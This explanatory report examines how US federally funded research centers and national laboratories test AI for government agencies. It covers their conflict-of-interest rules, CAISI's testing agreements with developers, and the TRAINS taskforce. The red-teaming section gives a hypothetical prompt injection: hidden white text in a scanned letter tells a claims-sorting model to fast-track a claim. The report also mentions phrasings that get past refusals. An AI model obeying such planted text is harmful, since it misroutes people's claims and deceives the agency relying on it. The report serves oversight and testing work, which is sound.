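# FFRDCs and national laboratories as government AI testing bodies

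## What FFRDCs and national laboratories are

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that the United States government funds and directs but does not staff. A university, nonprofit or company employs the staff and runs the center under a long-term agreement with a federal agency. The best-known examples are the Department of Energy's national laboratories, such as Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. Lesser-known examples include the six centers run by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that works for agencies on problems from air traffic to tax administration. Federal agencies now also ask these organizations to test artificial intelligence, for example to find out whether a chatbot could help someone make a weapon or whether a product an agency has bought works well enough to use.

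### Why the government set them up

*Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a Congressional Research Service background paper (Gallo, 2026), traces the arrangement to the effort during the Second World War to put scientists and engineers to work on military technology. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge began as sites for developing the atomic bomb. After the war the government still wanted that kind of help, but many people believed, as many still do, that civil service rules made it hard to recruit and keep good scientists. Many of those rules, including the ones on pay and hiring, do not apply to contractors. An agency could therefore own a laboratory, set its task and leave the hiring to a university or a company.

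The early centers went by the name Federal Contract Research Centers. In November 1967 the chairman of the Federal Council for Science and Technology, which coordinated science policy across agencies, gave them their present name and a set of criteria. A center had to draw at least 70 percent of its funding from the federal government, typically from one agency, and to have a relationship with that agency of about five years or more. Since 1990 the governing text has been part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's common rulebook for buying goods and services. (Anyone looking it up will meet two numberings, because the Department of Energy (2025) and other agencies have a rewritten version that moves the rules from section 35.017 to subpart 35.4.)

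The older text, under the heading *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, reserves these bodies for long-term needs that neither an agency's own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. An FFRDC differs from an ordinary contractor mostly in its access to information. Its staff may see government and supplier data, including trade secrets, well beyond what a normal contract would allow. In return, the center must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use what it learns to compete with private firms. Julie Bowen, MITRE's general counsel, describes the same bargain in MITRE's *FFRDCs—A Primer* (2025), where she calls the centers "private-sector resources, operating in the public interest". An organization that sells no software can inspect a vendor's code on the Army's behalf, which a rival vendor could hardly do.

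People have long disputed whether the government still needs FFRDCs. Gallo quotes a 1997 report by the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, which found the lack of competition for much FFRDC work unjustified. In 2016 the Defense Business Board, another panel, found that for-profit firms could supply most of the technical services that once only FFRDCs offered, but that there were still sound reasons to use FFRDCs when work raised conflicts of interest or involved confidential competitive information. AI testing fits that exception fairly well, since a tester may have to handle the secrets of several rival developers. It fits the original rationale for FFRDCs less well, because private industry has people who know how to test language models.

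### Sponsors, operators and agreements

The *sponsor* is the federal agency that funds and oversees an FFRDC and is responsible for its overall use. If several agencies share a center, one is the primary sponsor. The *operating contractor* is the university, nonprofit or company that employs the staff and runs the center. A center can continue under a new contractor. For example, the Department of Energy sponsors Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where a Honeywell subsidiary replaced a Lockheed Martin subsidiary as the operating contractor in May 2017.

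The parties that establish an FFRDC draw up a written *sponsoring agreement*. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Sponsoring agreements*, requires it to set the center's mission and ensure that the center is reassessed periodically. The agreement can be part of the operating contract or a separate document. Each term lasts at most five years, but the sponsor can renew it after a review, and renewals can continue for decades. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked under the same contract since 1964, according to Gallo. Other agencies, which the regulation calls nonsponsors, may also pay an FFRDC for particular jobs that the private sector cannot do.

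University-affiliated research centers are easy to confuse with FFRDCs. There are 15, all with sponsors in the Defense Department, and like FFRDCs they have long relationships with their sponsors and access to sensitive information. But each must belong to a university and include education in its mission, and they have more freedom to compete for public and private contracts. They are also supervised less closely than Defense Department FFRDCs, where the primary sponsor must approve every piece of work before it goes on contract.

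FFRDCs also differ from laboratories that the government staffs itself. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, runs several of these. According to Bureauify's web directory *DOE National Laboratories*, the Energy Department has one national laboratory of this kind, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The laboratory's absence from the official list of FFRDCs suggests that the directory is right.

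### How many there are, and which ones MITRE runs

The National Science Foundation keeps that list through its statistics center, NCSES. The February 2026 edition of NCSES's *Master Government List of Federally Funded R&D Centers* (2026) lists 41 FFRDCs. The Energy Department sponsors 16 and the Defense Department 10. (Recent documents also call the Defense Department the Department of War.) The National Science Foundation sponsors five, several of them astronomical observatories. Other agencies, including Homeland Security and NASA, sponsor the rest. Gallo counts 26 research laboratories, 10 centers for studies and analysis, and 5 systems engineering centers, whose work includes testing whether complex systems perform as they should.

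FFRDCs spent over $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024, about 17 percent of all federally funded research and development, up from 5 percent in 1953. Businesses supplied $173 million, or less than 1 percent, of the $23.5 billion that the centers spent on research in fiscal year 2020, according to NCSES's *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (2026). Congress has barred the Defense Department from creating new FFRDCs in every annual defense appropriation since 1993, so any AI testing the department wants from an FFRDC has to go to an existing center.

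MITRE operates six FFRDCs, more than any other organization. RAND, a policy research organization, operates four, and the Institute for Defense Analyses operates three. The names and sponsors below follow the master list. MITRE's *R&D Centers* lists two of MITRE's six under newer names, the Health FFRDC and the National Cybersecurity FFRDC.

| MITRE center | Sponsor | Founded |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Engineering Center | Defense Department | 1958 |
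| Center for Advanced Aviation System Development | Federal Aviation Administration | 1990 |
| Center for Enterprise Modernization | Treasury and its Internal Revenue Service, with Veterans Affairs, the Social Security Administration and Commerce | 1998 |
| Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute | Department of Homeland Security | 2009 |
| CMS Alliance to Modernize Healthcare | Department of Health and Human Services | 2012 |
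| National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence | NIST | 2014 |

### Evaluation, red teaming and assurance

People who test AI use these terms loosely, sometimes using different ones for the same work. To see how they differ, suppose a benefits agency buys a language model to read incoming disability claims and sort them into queues: simple claims for quick payment, incomplete ones for a letter asking for documents, and hard ones for a specialist.

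An *evaluation* is a test that measures what a model or system can do or how it behaves. Here the testers might run the model on 5,000 claims that experienced clerks have already sorted and count the matches. If the model agrees with the clerks 96 percent of the time, an office with 10,000 claims a week would see about 400 go to a queue that a clerk would not have chosen. Careful testers break the score down by group to check whether those 400 claims come disproportionately from people with rare conditions or handwritten forms. They also repeat the run, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

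*Red teaming* means trying to make the system fail or cause harm. One tester might hide white text in a scanned doctor's letter, telling the model to put the claim in the fast queue. Another might look for innocent phrasings that make the model give a valid claim the lowest priority. If the hidden text works in one attempt out of fifty, the team has found a real weakness but doesn't know how often claimants will try the trick. If the team finds nothing, it may just have run out of time or ideas.

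*Assurance* is a reasoned judgment, based on tests and other evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If a model sorts claims into queues, a 4 percent error rate might be tolerable when a misplaced claim is delayed by two days and a clerk reads every file before anyone is paid. The same rate would be alarming if the queue determined who got paid. The judgment therefore depends on facts that testing the model cannot reveal, such as who checks its work, how appeals are handled, and whether the vendor may replace it with a new version.

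A recent federal example shows how far a test score can be from that judgment. In October 2026, Scale AI released a benchmark (a standardized test for AI models) that it had developed with the Commerce Department's AI testing center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 models on it and says that they were generally right about half the time, the best about two-thirds, and that they mostly went on answering even after recognizing a question as potentially dangerous. The company wants to learn about *uplift*, meaning how much better a person does a harmful or difficult task with a model than without it. The models' scores are only indirect evidence of uplift, and measuring it directly requires comparing people who work with the model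 to people who work without it. No benchmark can settle how much uplift is too much.

### Who tests, and under what names

Scale's government partner has had three names in about three years. It opened inside NIST in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, under an executive order from President Biden. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his explanation that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The stated mission shifted toward American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI.

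The center continued to test models for national security risks after the change. In its staff announcement, NIST (2025) kept the center as industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. TRAINS, a taskforce through which agencies and national laboratories test models together, started in November 2024, when the center still had its old name, and kept growing. By May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies, according to an update to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

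CAISI received its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. On September 29, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directed executive agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". By the next day, NIST had retitled its AI page *Super intelligence* (2017). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those that the Commerce Department announced for CAISI in 2025.

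For now, SI covers the same systems that federal law already defines as AI, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains, and existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. That could change, because the president's science adviser has 60 days from the order to propose a new legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The new term could also be misread. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* points out that AI researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical stage at which machines surpass people in every domain, but in a federal document written after September 2026 it may refer to a program that sorts benefit claims.

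CAISSI is one tester among several:

| Body | Status | Part in testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Office within NIST | Leads unclassified evaluations of American and foreign models, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department intelligence agency | Its director decides which models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability |
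| National laboratories | Nearly all FFRDCs | Contribute scientific expertise and facilities; ten of them joined TRAINS at its start |
| MITRE and other nonprofit centers | FFRDCs | Assess AI systems for the agencies that sponsor them |
| Defense Department offices | Federal offices | Test the AI that the military buys and fields |

If the Department of Veterans Affairs were buying the claims model, it could ask MITRE's Center for Enterprise Modernization, which it co-sponsors, to test the product. MITRE sells no competing model and, if the rules work, has no stake in the vendor's success. But the department helps pay for the center, and its officials may already have promised Congress that the new system will shorten the backlog. The center could therefore be independent of the company that made the model without being independent of the agency that wants to use it. Credibility is a separate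 matter, and depends on who is judging the test and what evidence they have. The official who ordered the test can read all the results and question the engineers, while a veteran whose claim was mishandled may see a one-page summary or nothing.

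## The independence and conflict-of-interest rules

A few short paragraphs of the Federal Acquisition Regulation contain the rules that keep a center such as MITRE's independent of a software vendor. Section 35.402 of *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text that most agencies now follow, gives every FFRDC four duties that matter for testing. A center must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, be free of organizational conflicts of interest, disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms.

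### What each duty requires

The duty of objectivity and independence is the broadest and vaguest. The regulation defines neither word and does not specify from whom a center must be independent. It does treat a long relationship with the government as a source of independence, which should help a center stay objective and understand its sponsor's needs. This makes some sense, because an engineer who expects the center to be working for the Army in ten years does not depend on the goodwill of the colonel who ordered this month's test. But the Army still pays for the center, and the regulation gives the engineer no guidance for when objectivity conflicts with the sponsor's needs.

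An organizational conflict of interest is a tie or role that could bias an organization's work for the government or give it an unfair advantage. Ordinary contractors can have such conflicts and still win work. Under subpart 9.5 of the codified regulation, a contracting officer (the official who signs for the government) must avoid, neutralize or mitigate a significant conflict before awarding a contract, and an agency head can waive the rules. The standard for an FFRDC is stricter on paper, because the center must be free of conflicts. The FFRDC rules contain no waiver of their own and no procedure for a conflict discovered during a test.

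The full-disclosure rule requires a center to disclose its affairs only to its sponsor, not to Congress, the public or other agencies that use the center. A parenthesis in the provision on establishing a center narrows the duty further, to the center's affairs "as an FFRDC". The Honeywell subsidiary that runs Sandia must therefore tell the Energy Department about Sandia's business. The rule would not cover a deal between another Honeywell division and an AI developer, although other clauses in the operating contract might.

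A center may not use its access to information or facilities to compete with private firms, and its sponsoring agreement must bar it from bidding against them for federal contracts, except contracts to run an FFRDC. It can still answer an agency's request for information about its capabilities, unless the sponsor objects. Because of this ban on competing, a developer that lets a center's engineers examine an unreleased AI model need not fear that the center will later bid against it. The protection is weaker where the center has a commercial parent, since the ban need not cover the other work of a parent or sister company.

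### The sponsoring agreement and its renewal

The regulation leaves much of a sponsoring agreement to the parties but sets a minimum, which the sponsor can meet in the agreement itself or in its own policies. In the older wording of *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements*, as in the rewrite, the documents must cover:

- the center's purpose;
- how the relationship would end, including who would own the equipment and buildings;
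- how to identify any reserves the center builds up, and what to do with them;
- the ban on bidding against private firms;
- whether the center may work for anyone besides its sponsor and, if so, for whom and by what procedure.

Nothing on this list concerns the results of the center's work. An agreement could give the center a right to publish its test reports or a way to record a disagreement with the sponsor, but it would still comply without either.

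Before renewing an agreement, which can last up to five years, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center and whether another source could do the work. The review also covers how cost-effectively the center's managers run it and whether it still meets the conditions for setting up an FFRDC. The sponsor must also assess how well the center serves its needs, including the center's ability to maintain "its objectivity, independence, quick response capability", current expertise and familiarity with those needs. Independence is one item on a list that mostly covers what a customer would want from any supplier. The head of the sponsoring agency decides whether to renew.

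A review every five years is also a slow check on AI testing. A center that tested one model a month would finish about 60 tests between reviews, and developers would have replaced most of those models by the time of the next review.

To set up a center, the sponsor must ensure that the government has the expertise to evaluate the center's work adequately and objectively. The sponsor must check this again at least every five years, because the renewal review must confirm that the founding conditions still hold. In the benefits example, someone in the government should be able to ask whether the 5,000 test claims were a fair sample and whether the clerks sorted them correctly. An agency that hires a center because it has no AI specialists of its own will struggle to do this. However, the rule refers to expertise in "the Government", so specialists at another agency, such as NIST, could presumably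 evaluate the work instead.

A sponsor that changes a center's basic purpose must meet the same conditions as for founding one, including giving 90 days' public notice and notifying the White House science office. Adding AI tests to a systems engineering center's work would probably not count as that kind of change. The rules allow any work that fits the center's mission, general scope or special competency, and these centers already test complex systems.

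### The legal status of the 2025 rewrite

Two versions of these rules coexist. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, which called for a simpler acquisition regulation. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which maintains the regulation, then posted replacement text on a government website without publishing it in the Federal Register. According to the National Law Review, agencies had 30 days to adopt the text through *class deviations*. A class deviation is an agency's standing instruction to its staff to depart from the regulation.

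The General Services Administration adopted the new Part 35 on July 24, 2025. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 35* (Koses, 2025) tells the agency's buyers to follow the new text instead of the codified part until the agency rescinds the instruction or the new text is added to the regulation. The Department of Commerce (2025), which sponsors MITRE's cybersecurity center through NIST, issued a deviation covering Parts 1 to 53. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted the model texts, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

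The codified regulation has not yet been updated, and its March 2026 edition still printed *35.017-1 Sponsoring agreements* with the old wording. On September 18, 2026, the council proposed a permanent revision of Part 35, which the National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) lists as case 2026-006. Comments are due on October 19, and the council has set no date for a final rule. Wiley's running commentary, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), notes that this round of proposals goes further than the texts agencies adopted in 2025, so the FFRDC wording could change again.

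Koses described the FFRDC policies as retained with "plain language improvements", and that is nearly right. All four duties survive. But a line-by-line comparison by another law firm, Schwabe's *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), shows some differences that could matter in a dispute:

| Point | Section 35.017 and its subsections | Subpart 35.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing with industry | "Not the Government's intent" | The center "must not" do it |
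| Outside work, if private firms cannot supply it | Allowed for customers "other than the sponsoring agency" | Allowed for "agencies other than its sponsor" |
| Outside customers given as examples | Other governments, nonprofit and profit organizations | Other governments and nonprofit organizations |
| Renewal review | "Should include" five assessments | The agency head must base the decision on the five |
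| Keeping a nonsponsor's work within the center's mission | The sponsor is responsible | The work must fit, but the text names nobody as responsible |

The firmer wording on the renewal review helps independence a little, since a sponsor can no longer argue that "should" lets it skip the assessment of objectivity. The change in the last row works against independence. The old text clearly required the sponsor to check that a job belonged at its center when another agency brought doubtful work there. The new text makes the agency that contracts directly with the center responsible for complying with the rules on competition, but doesn't say who must check that the job belongs there. Given what Koses wrote, the drafters probably did not intend a change, but a sponsor that wanted to avoid the check could still cite the omission.

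### Three kinds of organizational conflict

Under the acquisition regulation, an organization has a conflict of interest when its other activities or its relationships with others may leave it unable to give the government impartial advice, impair its objectivity, or give it an unfair competitive advantage. Lawyers sort these conflicts into three kinds, based mainly on decisions by the courts and by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, which hears complaints from companies that lose federal contracts.

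*Unequal access to information* arises when a company learns something through its government work that helps it win another contract. For example, a firm that tests a rival's AI model for the Army might see the rival's prices or unreleased design and then bid against it.

A company has a *biased ground rules* conflict when it helps set the terms of a competition it could enter. If a firm writes the Army's requirements for a document-sorting model and also sells such a model, it can tilt the requirements toward its own product, perhaps without meaning to.

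*Impaired objectivity* means that the judgments a company makes for the government could affect its other interests. The clearest case is a company evaluating its own product or one made by an affiliate or competitor.

These categories were developed for companies that want to win contracts. An FFRDC generally cannot bid for them, so it has little to gain from inside information or slanted requirements, although its parent organization might. Impaired objectivity is the larger risk when an FFRDC tests AI, because it can have research partners, a reputation and future projects to protect even if it sells no products.

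The conflict-of-interest rules are under revision. In January 2025 the Defense Department, the General Services Administration and NASA proposed a new version in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), which would have moved the rules from Part 9, on contractor qualifications, to Part 3. According to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten Part 3 does not carry out that plan, and the FAR Council intends to issue a conflict-of-interest policy later.

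### What the Defense and Energy Departments add

*235.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a section of the Defense Department's supplement to the regulation, bars the department from funding a center if a member of the center's board also sits on the board of a profit-making company with a Defense Department contract. The rule does not apply if the department has approved the center's conflict-of-interest policy for board members. It covers all money from fiscal year 1992 onward.

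Under the exception, a director of an AI company that sells to the Army could join the board of a center that tests the company's models, as long as the center had an approved policy. The policy might require her to leave when the board discussed AI testing. The rule does not address shares, consulting fees, or board members who once ran the military programs that the center now assesses.

The Energy Department's own acquisition regulation has long called for a conflict-of-interest clause in each contract for running one of its laboratories. The clause is meant to limit what passes between the laboratory and the contractor's parent company, including technical information. Another standard clause, on technology transfer (getting laboratory inventions into commercial use), requires procedures for avoiding actual and apparent conflicts when a laboratory does research with companies. Such research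 is often done under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside party share the work.

When an outside customer simply pays a laboratory for a job, the department calls it a strategic partnership project. A federal contracting officer must first find that the job suits the laboratory's mission, will not harm the department's own programs, and will not put the laboratory in direct competition with American companies. The customer normally pays the full cost. These procedures are more detailed than anything in subpart 35.4. They directly cover a laboratory's ties to companies but contain much less about its ties to the department.

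### Work for companies and other outsiders

*35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* defines a nonsponsor as any organization other than a sponsor, "in or outside of the Federal Government", that funds specific work at an FFRDC. An AI developer could therefore pay an FFRDC to test its model before release, if the sponsoring agreement allowed it.

A federal agency other than the sponsor usually orders work from a center under the Economy Act, a law that lets agencies buy from one another. The ordering agency must document for the sponsor how the job bears on competition with private industry, because a center may take the work only when private firms cannot supply it. That condition could be hard to meet for AI testing, since many firms can run a model through a set of questions. It may be easier to meet for tests involving chemical weapons, because far fewer firms have staff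 who know how to make a nerve agent and have permission to discuss it.

The new wording makes it less clear whether the same condition protects private testing firms when the customer is a company. The old sentence covered work for anyone but the sponsor, while the new one mentions only other agencies. A reader could conclude that work for a company is exempt from the condition, or that the sentence doesn't permit such work at all. The second reading is hard to reconcile with the definition of a nonsponsor, which the rewrite kept.

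Working for companies does not necessarily corrupt a tester, and a laboratory that tests for a developer also learns how the developer's models work. Businesses provide less than 1 percent of research funding across the 41 centers, but a single team could still get half its budget from one company, and the regulation sets no limit for individual teams.

### Three cases

Suppose a national laboratory is two years into a joint project with an AI developer, as several laboratories are. The developer supplies computing time and engineers. The Energy Department, which sponsors the laboratory, then asks it whether the developer's newest model gives useful help with dangerous chemistry. The conflict-of-interest rules plainly apply, because a bad result could damage the partnership, which puts the laboratory's objectivity in doubt. The laboratory must also disclose the partnership to the department,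 although the department probably already knows because it helped approve the project.

Subpart 35.4 does not settle what should happen next. If a center must be free of conflicts, another laboratory should run the test. Agencies are more flexible with ordinary contractors, and if the department took that approach here, it might let the laboratory keep the job as long as it used staff from outside the joint project and sent the report to independent reviewers. That could be the better choice if no other laboratory had the right chemists. The official who has to decide works for a department that may itself have promoted the partnership.

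A center that tests products against a standard it wrote has a subtler conflict of interest. The ban on biased ground rules would stop a software vendor from writing the standard and then selling the product. The center sells nothing, but its reputation is tied to the standard. Suppose it decides that a claims-sorting model is acceptable if it agrees with experienced clerks at least 95 percent of the time, and a year later it tests a product that scores 96 percent. If the clerks tended to misroute claims from people with rare conditions, the model could copy their mistakes and still pass, and the center would have some reason not to look too closely.

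The rules would clearly apply if the agency asked the center to evaluate the 95 percent standard, because the center would be reviewing its own work. It is doubtful whether they apply to the product test. A careful agency would have a different group check the standard, especially if Congress took up proposals to appoint FFRDCs as official assessors of AI models.

In the last case the sponsor has already decided to deploy the model. The Treasury, say, has bought a model to select tax returns for audit and told Congress that it will start using it in March. In January it asks MITRE's Center for Enterprise Modernization to test the model, and the engineers find that it selects far too many returns from small farms. The center has no tie to the vendor, has disclosed everything to the Treasury, and competes with nobody. It also has no organizational conflict under the usual definition, which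 concerns an organization's *other* activities and relationships, because working for the Treasury is the center's main job.

That leaves the general duty of objectivity, which the engineers could cite if an official asked them to soften the finding. But the Treasury pays for the test and receives the report, and its secretary decides whether to renew the center's agreement. The engineers would be a little safer if the pressure came from Veterans Affairs, which is only a co-sponsor. The Treasury has to coordinate the renewal review with the co-sponsors, but they don't make the decision.

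### Protection from industry and from the sponsor

As the cases suggest, the rules guard much more closely against commercial interests than against the sponsor's interests. A center may not have conflicting ties, bid against companies or exploit their secrets, and it may not manufacture in quantity unless a statute authorizes it. Before founding a center, the sponsor must check that other sources cannot meet the need, and it must consider alternatives again at each renewal. Several of these provisions exist to protect companies from a subsidized rival, but they also remove much of a tester's motive to favor or harm a vendor.

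By definition, the sponsor manages, monitors and funds the center, and few provisions restrain it. It must keep its support reasonably continuous, but only as far as is consistent with the agency's needs. This requirement might discourage a sudden cut after an unwelcome report. An agency that decides to drop a center must tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take over. That could save a center with several customers, but it would help little if the center had angered its only one.

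The agency also decides whether to share research results. Research contracts must require technical reports, and agencies "should share" results with the rest of the government and the private sector, subject to security and data protection rules. But nothing in subpart 35.4 entitles a center to publish a finding that its sponsor prefers to withhold.

A reasonable defense of this design is that FFRDCs exist to give agencies honest technical advice for their own use, so an agency that pressures its adviser mostly harms itself. If the Army ignores a warning that a targeting system fails in fog, it will be left with a faulty system. On this view, a vendor has far more reason than the sponsor to want a false result, so the rules are right to focus on vendors.

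The defense works best when a mistake hurts the agency itself and the officials responsible are still there when the harm appears. Neither condition is certain with AI. If the Treasury's model picks the wrong tax returns, farmers pay for accountants while the department reports that it launched on time. If an agency overlooks evidence that a commercial model helps people make weapons, anyone may be harmed. In such cases the public needs a tester that is also independent of the agency, but the regulation does little to ensure this beyond using the words "objectivity and independence".

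### How agencies and auditors enforce the rules

In ordinary contracting, losing bidders do much of the work of enforcing conflict-of-interest rules. They can complain to GAO or a court that the winner had a conflict, and they have a strong incentive to look for evidence. When a sponsor gives a test to its own FFRDC, there is usually no competition, so there is no losing bidder to complain. Enforcement falls to the sponsor's officials, GAO's auditors and inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside agencies.

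In October 2008 GAO reported on how four departments managed their FFRDCs. The Defense and Energy Departments had given their centers specific instructions for handling employees' private interests, such as an engineer's shares in a company whose product she assesses. Homeland Security and Health and Human Services also required safeguards, but GAO found their policies too general to ensure that centers would handle such conflicts consistently. MITRE's present centers for those two departments date from 2009 and 2012, so the report does not cover them. Its findings still show that sponsors under the same federal regulation can adopt quite different safeguards.

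GAO concluded in October 2013 that the Energy Department needed to improve its oversight of the work its laboratories did for other customers. Laboratories that test AI for developers or other agencies depend on the same kind of oversight.

In the best-known enforcement case, the Energy Department's inspector general reported in November 2014 that Sandia Corporation, the Lockheed Martin subsidiary that then ran Sandia National Laboratories, had used federal money to campaign for a contract extension without competition. In 2015, several years after the conduct began, the company agreed to pay about $4.8 million to settle the government's claims that it had misused public money. Neither this inquiry nor the two GAO reviews was meant to determine whether a center had changed a technical finding to please its sponsor.

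## How a frontier model reaches government testers

An agency can order its own FFRDC to run a test, but it can't order a company to supply the model. This matters most for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because the government wants to test them before release. Congress has left such testing voluntary, so an unreleased model reaches a national laboratory only if its developer agrees to share it, and often through another agency.

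### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. They promised CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for informing the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

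On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of unreleased state-of-the-art models. PYMNTS describes all of them as tests before release, but NIST gives the number just after mentioning tests both before and after release, so some may have been of models that were already public.

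### What the developer hands over

In the simplest form of access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and testers use an interface to send it questions or tasks over a network and record its responses. At the other extreme, the developer gives the testers the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model.

A developer also has to choose whether to share the ordinary version of a model or one with reduced safeguards. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers, and the second version lacks some of this protection. If testers asked both versions 100 questions about breaking into a water utility's control system, the ordinary version might refuse 95 and the version with reduced safeguards might answer 70 correctly. That would show that the refusals work fairly well against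 direct requests, but that anyone who found a way around them would get a capable assistant.

| What testers receive | What they can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Send questions and tasks, and record the answers | The developer may see the questions, and controls the computers |
| Version with reduced safeguards, through an interface or as weights | Find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse | It differs from the product that the public will use |
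| Weights | Run the model on their own computers, retrain it and study its inner workings | They need costly hardware, and a thief could copy the whole model |

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. Sharing these versions is a concession, since they could do the most damage if leaked. NIST did not specify in its announcement whether testers get an interface or the weights, but the agreements support testing in classified environments. Classified networks normally have no connection to the public internet, so a test there probably needs a copy of the model inside a secure facility.

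Before sharing anything, a developer will want to settle who may use the model, what they may record and what happens to any copy afterwards. The ban on FFRDCs competing with private firms gives the developer some protection, but a confidentiality promise that bound only federal employees would not cover a laboratory's contractor staff.

### TRAINS and the ten laboratories

NIST measures many things, but it doesn't design nuclear weapons. For that sort of knowledge CAISI can turn to TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the taskforce that it chairs. The founding members were:

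- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office;
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories;
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA);
- the National Institutes of Health.

NIST tasked every member with contributing expertise and equipment, developing new evaluation methods and benchmarks, and carrying out joint risk assessments and red teaming. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, critical infrastructure, and conventional military capabilities. In its announcement, NIST didn't name the ten laboratories or divide the subjects among members, though the Energy Department's laboratories would presumably take nuclear questions and CISA the power grid.

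Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), in Washington State, announced that it had joined the taskforce and chosen two representatives (PNNL, 2024): Jessica Baweja, an applied research psychologist, and Nathan Hodas, who led the laboratory's investment in generative AI. Baweja said that the taskforce would let experts evaluate models before deployment, and that PNNL could help determine whether people might use them for harm. A psychologist suits this work because the harm a model can do depends partly on how people use it. Hodas hoped to learn which safeguards new models need.

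Under the 2026 agreements, evaluators from across government "may participate" in an evaluation, so a laboratory's membership doesn't mean that it tests every model. Laboratory nuclear physicists or chemists may not have examined every model among CAISI's 40.

NIST also formed a more direct link to the laboratories in August 2026, when it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Energy Department's Office of Science, which sponsors several of them, including PNNL. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the memorandum's purpose as advancing AI work under the Genesis Mission, the department's program for using AI in science. That purpose is much broader than testing, so the memorandum alone doesn't show that the laboratories will evaluate more frontier models.

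### What happens after the test

The evaluators give feedback through TRAINS, and NIST expects CAISI's agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". If testers find a phrasing that gets past a model's refusals, the developer can retrain the model or add a filter, and the testers can try again. The developer can also decide the problem is tolerable and release the model anyway, since the agreements, as NIST describes them, give the testers no veto.

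That leaves persuasion and publicity. Publicity may have weakened, because Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cites reports that CAISI received orders to stop publishing its findings. A developer could still respond to a private warning, since it has its own reasons to avoid selling a model that helps criminals break into hospitals, and it is easier to fix a flaw before release than to explain it afterwards.

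### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. By May the NSA was testing it, and the administration was debating whether the Commerce Department or the intelligence agencies should oversee such evaluations, according to Defense One (2026). Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, gives the NSA the central role (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

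The order told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days and to set a threshold. The order calls models that exceed the threshold *covered frontier models*. The NSA director determines which models qualify after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Defense Department officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

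The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it a company can:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners";
- help choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

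The order makes this access subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, permitted use and nondisclosure, but does not set their terms. The law firm Ropes & Gray therefore advised developers to scrutinize the details before joining. The section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

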